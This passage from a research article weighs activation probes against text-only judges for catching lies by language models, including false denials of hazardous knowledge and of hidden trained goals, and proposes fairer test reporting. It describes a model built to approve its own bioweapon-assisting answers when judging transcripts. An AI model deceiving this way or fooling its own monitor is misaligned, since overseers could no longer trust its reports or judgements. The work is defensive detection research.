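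Al Zami and colleagues also applied their own detectors to these datasets after the contest. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions averaged 0.78, which would have placed it fifth of 30. This score is weak evidence of transfer from instructed lies, because lies and honest answers differed in so many ways that random directions reached 0.80 or more on five of the eight datasets. The probe beat the top of the random range by more than 0.01 on only three datasets.

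EleutherAI found a clearer problem with probes when, after the contest, it ran five fixed linear probes on 28 datasets with 6,168 examples of lies, denials, hidden traits and other behaviours. Every probe worked very well on some datasets but scored honest answers as significantly more deceptive than lies on at least one other. These reversals show only that the probes had not isolated a shared signal. The datasets could still share one, as in the earlier example with two features.

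Self-judgement won the white-box track, but this does not establish that the models have a dedicated signal of lying. A suspect that has learned the capital of Australia can mark the answer "Sydney" as false, whoever gave it. The method also depends on the suspect judging its own answers honestly. The FAR.AI team built a model that judges the safety of transcripts accurately, except that it always approves its own answers that help with biological weapons. It can identify its own writing without any label. A simple linear probe would not make this exception for the suspect.

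### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

Most of the example lies that EleutherAI published from the contest's development data were simple factual errors, such as naming Laramie as Wyoming's capital. A judge with general knowledge can catch these, so they are a poor test of whether activations contain anything the text does not. Moustafa and colleagues report that the detectors in Liars' Bench performed worst when the transcript alone did not show whether the model was lying. A language-model judge was the best detector overall but could not identify the false denials of hazardous knowledge described in the first section.

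Al Zami and colleagues kept only identical replies to remove clues from the wording, and looked for a direction that reflects what the model knows. They wrote 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They attached the same denials to both groups and took the difference between the two groups' average activations, without using any labelled lies.

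On identical denials, this direction gave the following AUROCs:

| Model | Knowledge direction | Top of the range for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The results for Llama and Mistral suggest that activations contain information about what a model knows, even when it always gives the same reply. The Gemma test had only 34 lies, and its replies shared only their opening sentence. But a direction that tracks knowledge may not track lying, because a detector can identify a false denial just by detecting that the model knows the answer. When Gemma was instructed to lie about facts, the same kind of direction scored 0.277, usually ranking honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

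A detector that reads only the text can sometimes tell lies from honest replies even when the replies are identical, because the questions differ. EleutherAI tested this with 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had always answered correctly and 60 that it had always answered wrongly. Every question received the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. Three judge models separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether a small Qwen model could answer each question gave an AUROC of about 0.82.

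Language models learn from much of the same text, so what one model knows is a good guide to what another knows. When EleutherAI compared only questions on which the judge's knowledge was the same, the remaining separation was no better than chance. The same check would be useful for hazardous questions. If a judge's ability to answer them predicted the lies as well as Al Zami and colleagues' direction did (0.793 and 0.840), that direction would be weaker evidence of something private to the suspect.

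Secrets learned in training are harder for an outside judge to detect, because its general knowledge doesn't include another model's hidden goal. The judge in Cooney and colleagues' tests did well on such secrets only because it could read reasoning that revealed them. *Telling FIBS* removes that advantage by using two models that made the same denial, although only one had the hidden goal.

White-box and black-box detectors therefore compare differently depending on where the evidence of the lie is:

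| Evidence of the lie | Without activations | With activations |
|---|---|---|
| The reply contradicts a widely known fact (instructed lies, Goyal and colleagues) | 0.78 to 0.91 from a simple text classifier | 0.99 |
| The model denies knowing a trivia answer, in identical words (EleutherAI) | 0.66 to 0.76 from judges, 0.82 from whether a judge knows the answer | not tested |
| The model denies knowing a hazardous answer, in identical words (Al Zami and colleagues) | no help from the wording, and no test of the judge's own knowledge | 0.59 to 0.84 |
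| The model denies a goal from its training (*Telling FIBS*) | no useful evidence in the denial | 0.995 for one pair of models |

The last row is the best evidence here that a probe can use something beyond the text, but it covers only one secret, and the probe may have detected some other effect of the training.

### What a fair test would report

The fairer transfer test described earlier leaves out one kind of lie and compares the general probe with one trained on that kind. Researchers should run it for each kind in turn and report the scores separately, alongside that of the best text-only reader. Different combinations have different explanations:

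| Probe trained on other kinds | Best text-only reader | Probe trained on this kind | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | chance | high | the kinds share something inside the model |
| high | high | high | a shared signal, or cues visible in the text |
| chance | high | high | the general probe missed cues that were available in the text |
| chance | chance | high | a separate signal, a shared one that the general probe missed, or cues peculiar to the dataset |
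| chance | chance | chance | no signal that these detectors can find, or answers that are not lies |

A score should count as high only if it clearly exceeds the range for random directions on the same examples, since that range reached 0.86 on one of the contest's datasets. The text-only reader should have the same transcript and as much general knowledge as possible. Honest and false replies should follow the same prompt. Otherwise, a probe may detect differences between prompts, as several probes did in von Klinski and colleagues' persona tests.

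The report should also give the share of lies caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. The *AgentDecept* probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of the records containing falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. On Liars' Bench, none of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues tested at strict thresholds caught half of the lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Researchers should choose the threshold without using examples of the missing kind of lie, because those examples wouldn't be available when the detector is in use.

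Readers also need to know, for every kind of lie, how the researchers checked that the model believed the opposite of what it said and how many labels changed on review.

The test should also include false statements that the model does not assert, such as a user's mistake or the model's quotation of it. Separate false-alarm rates for these statements would show whether the shared signal found by the probe marks lying or only falsity.
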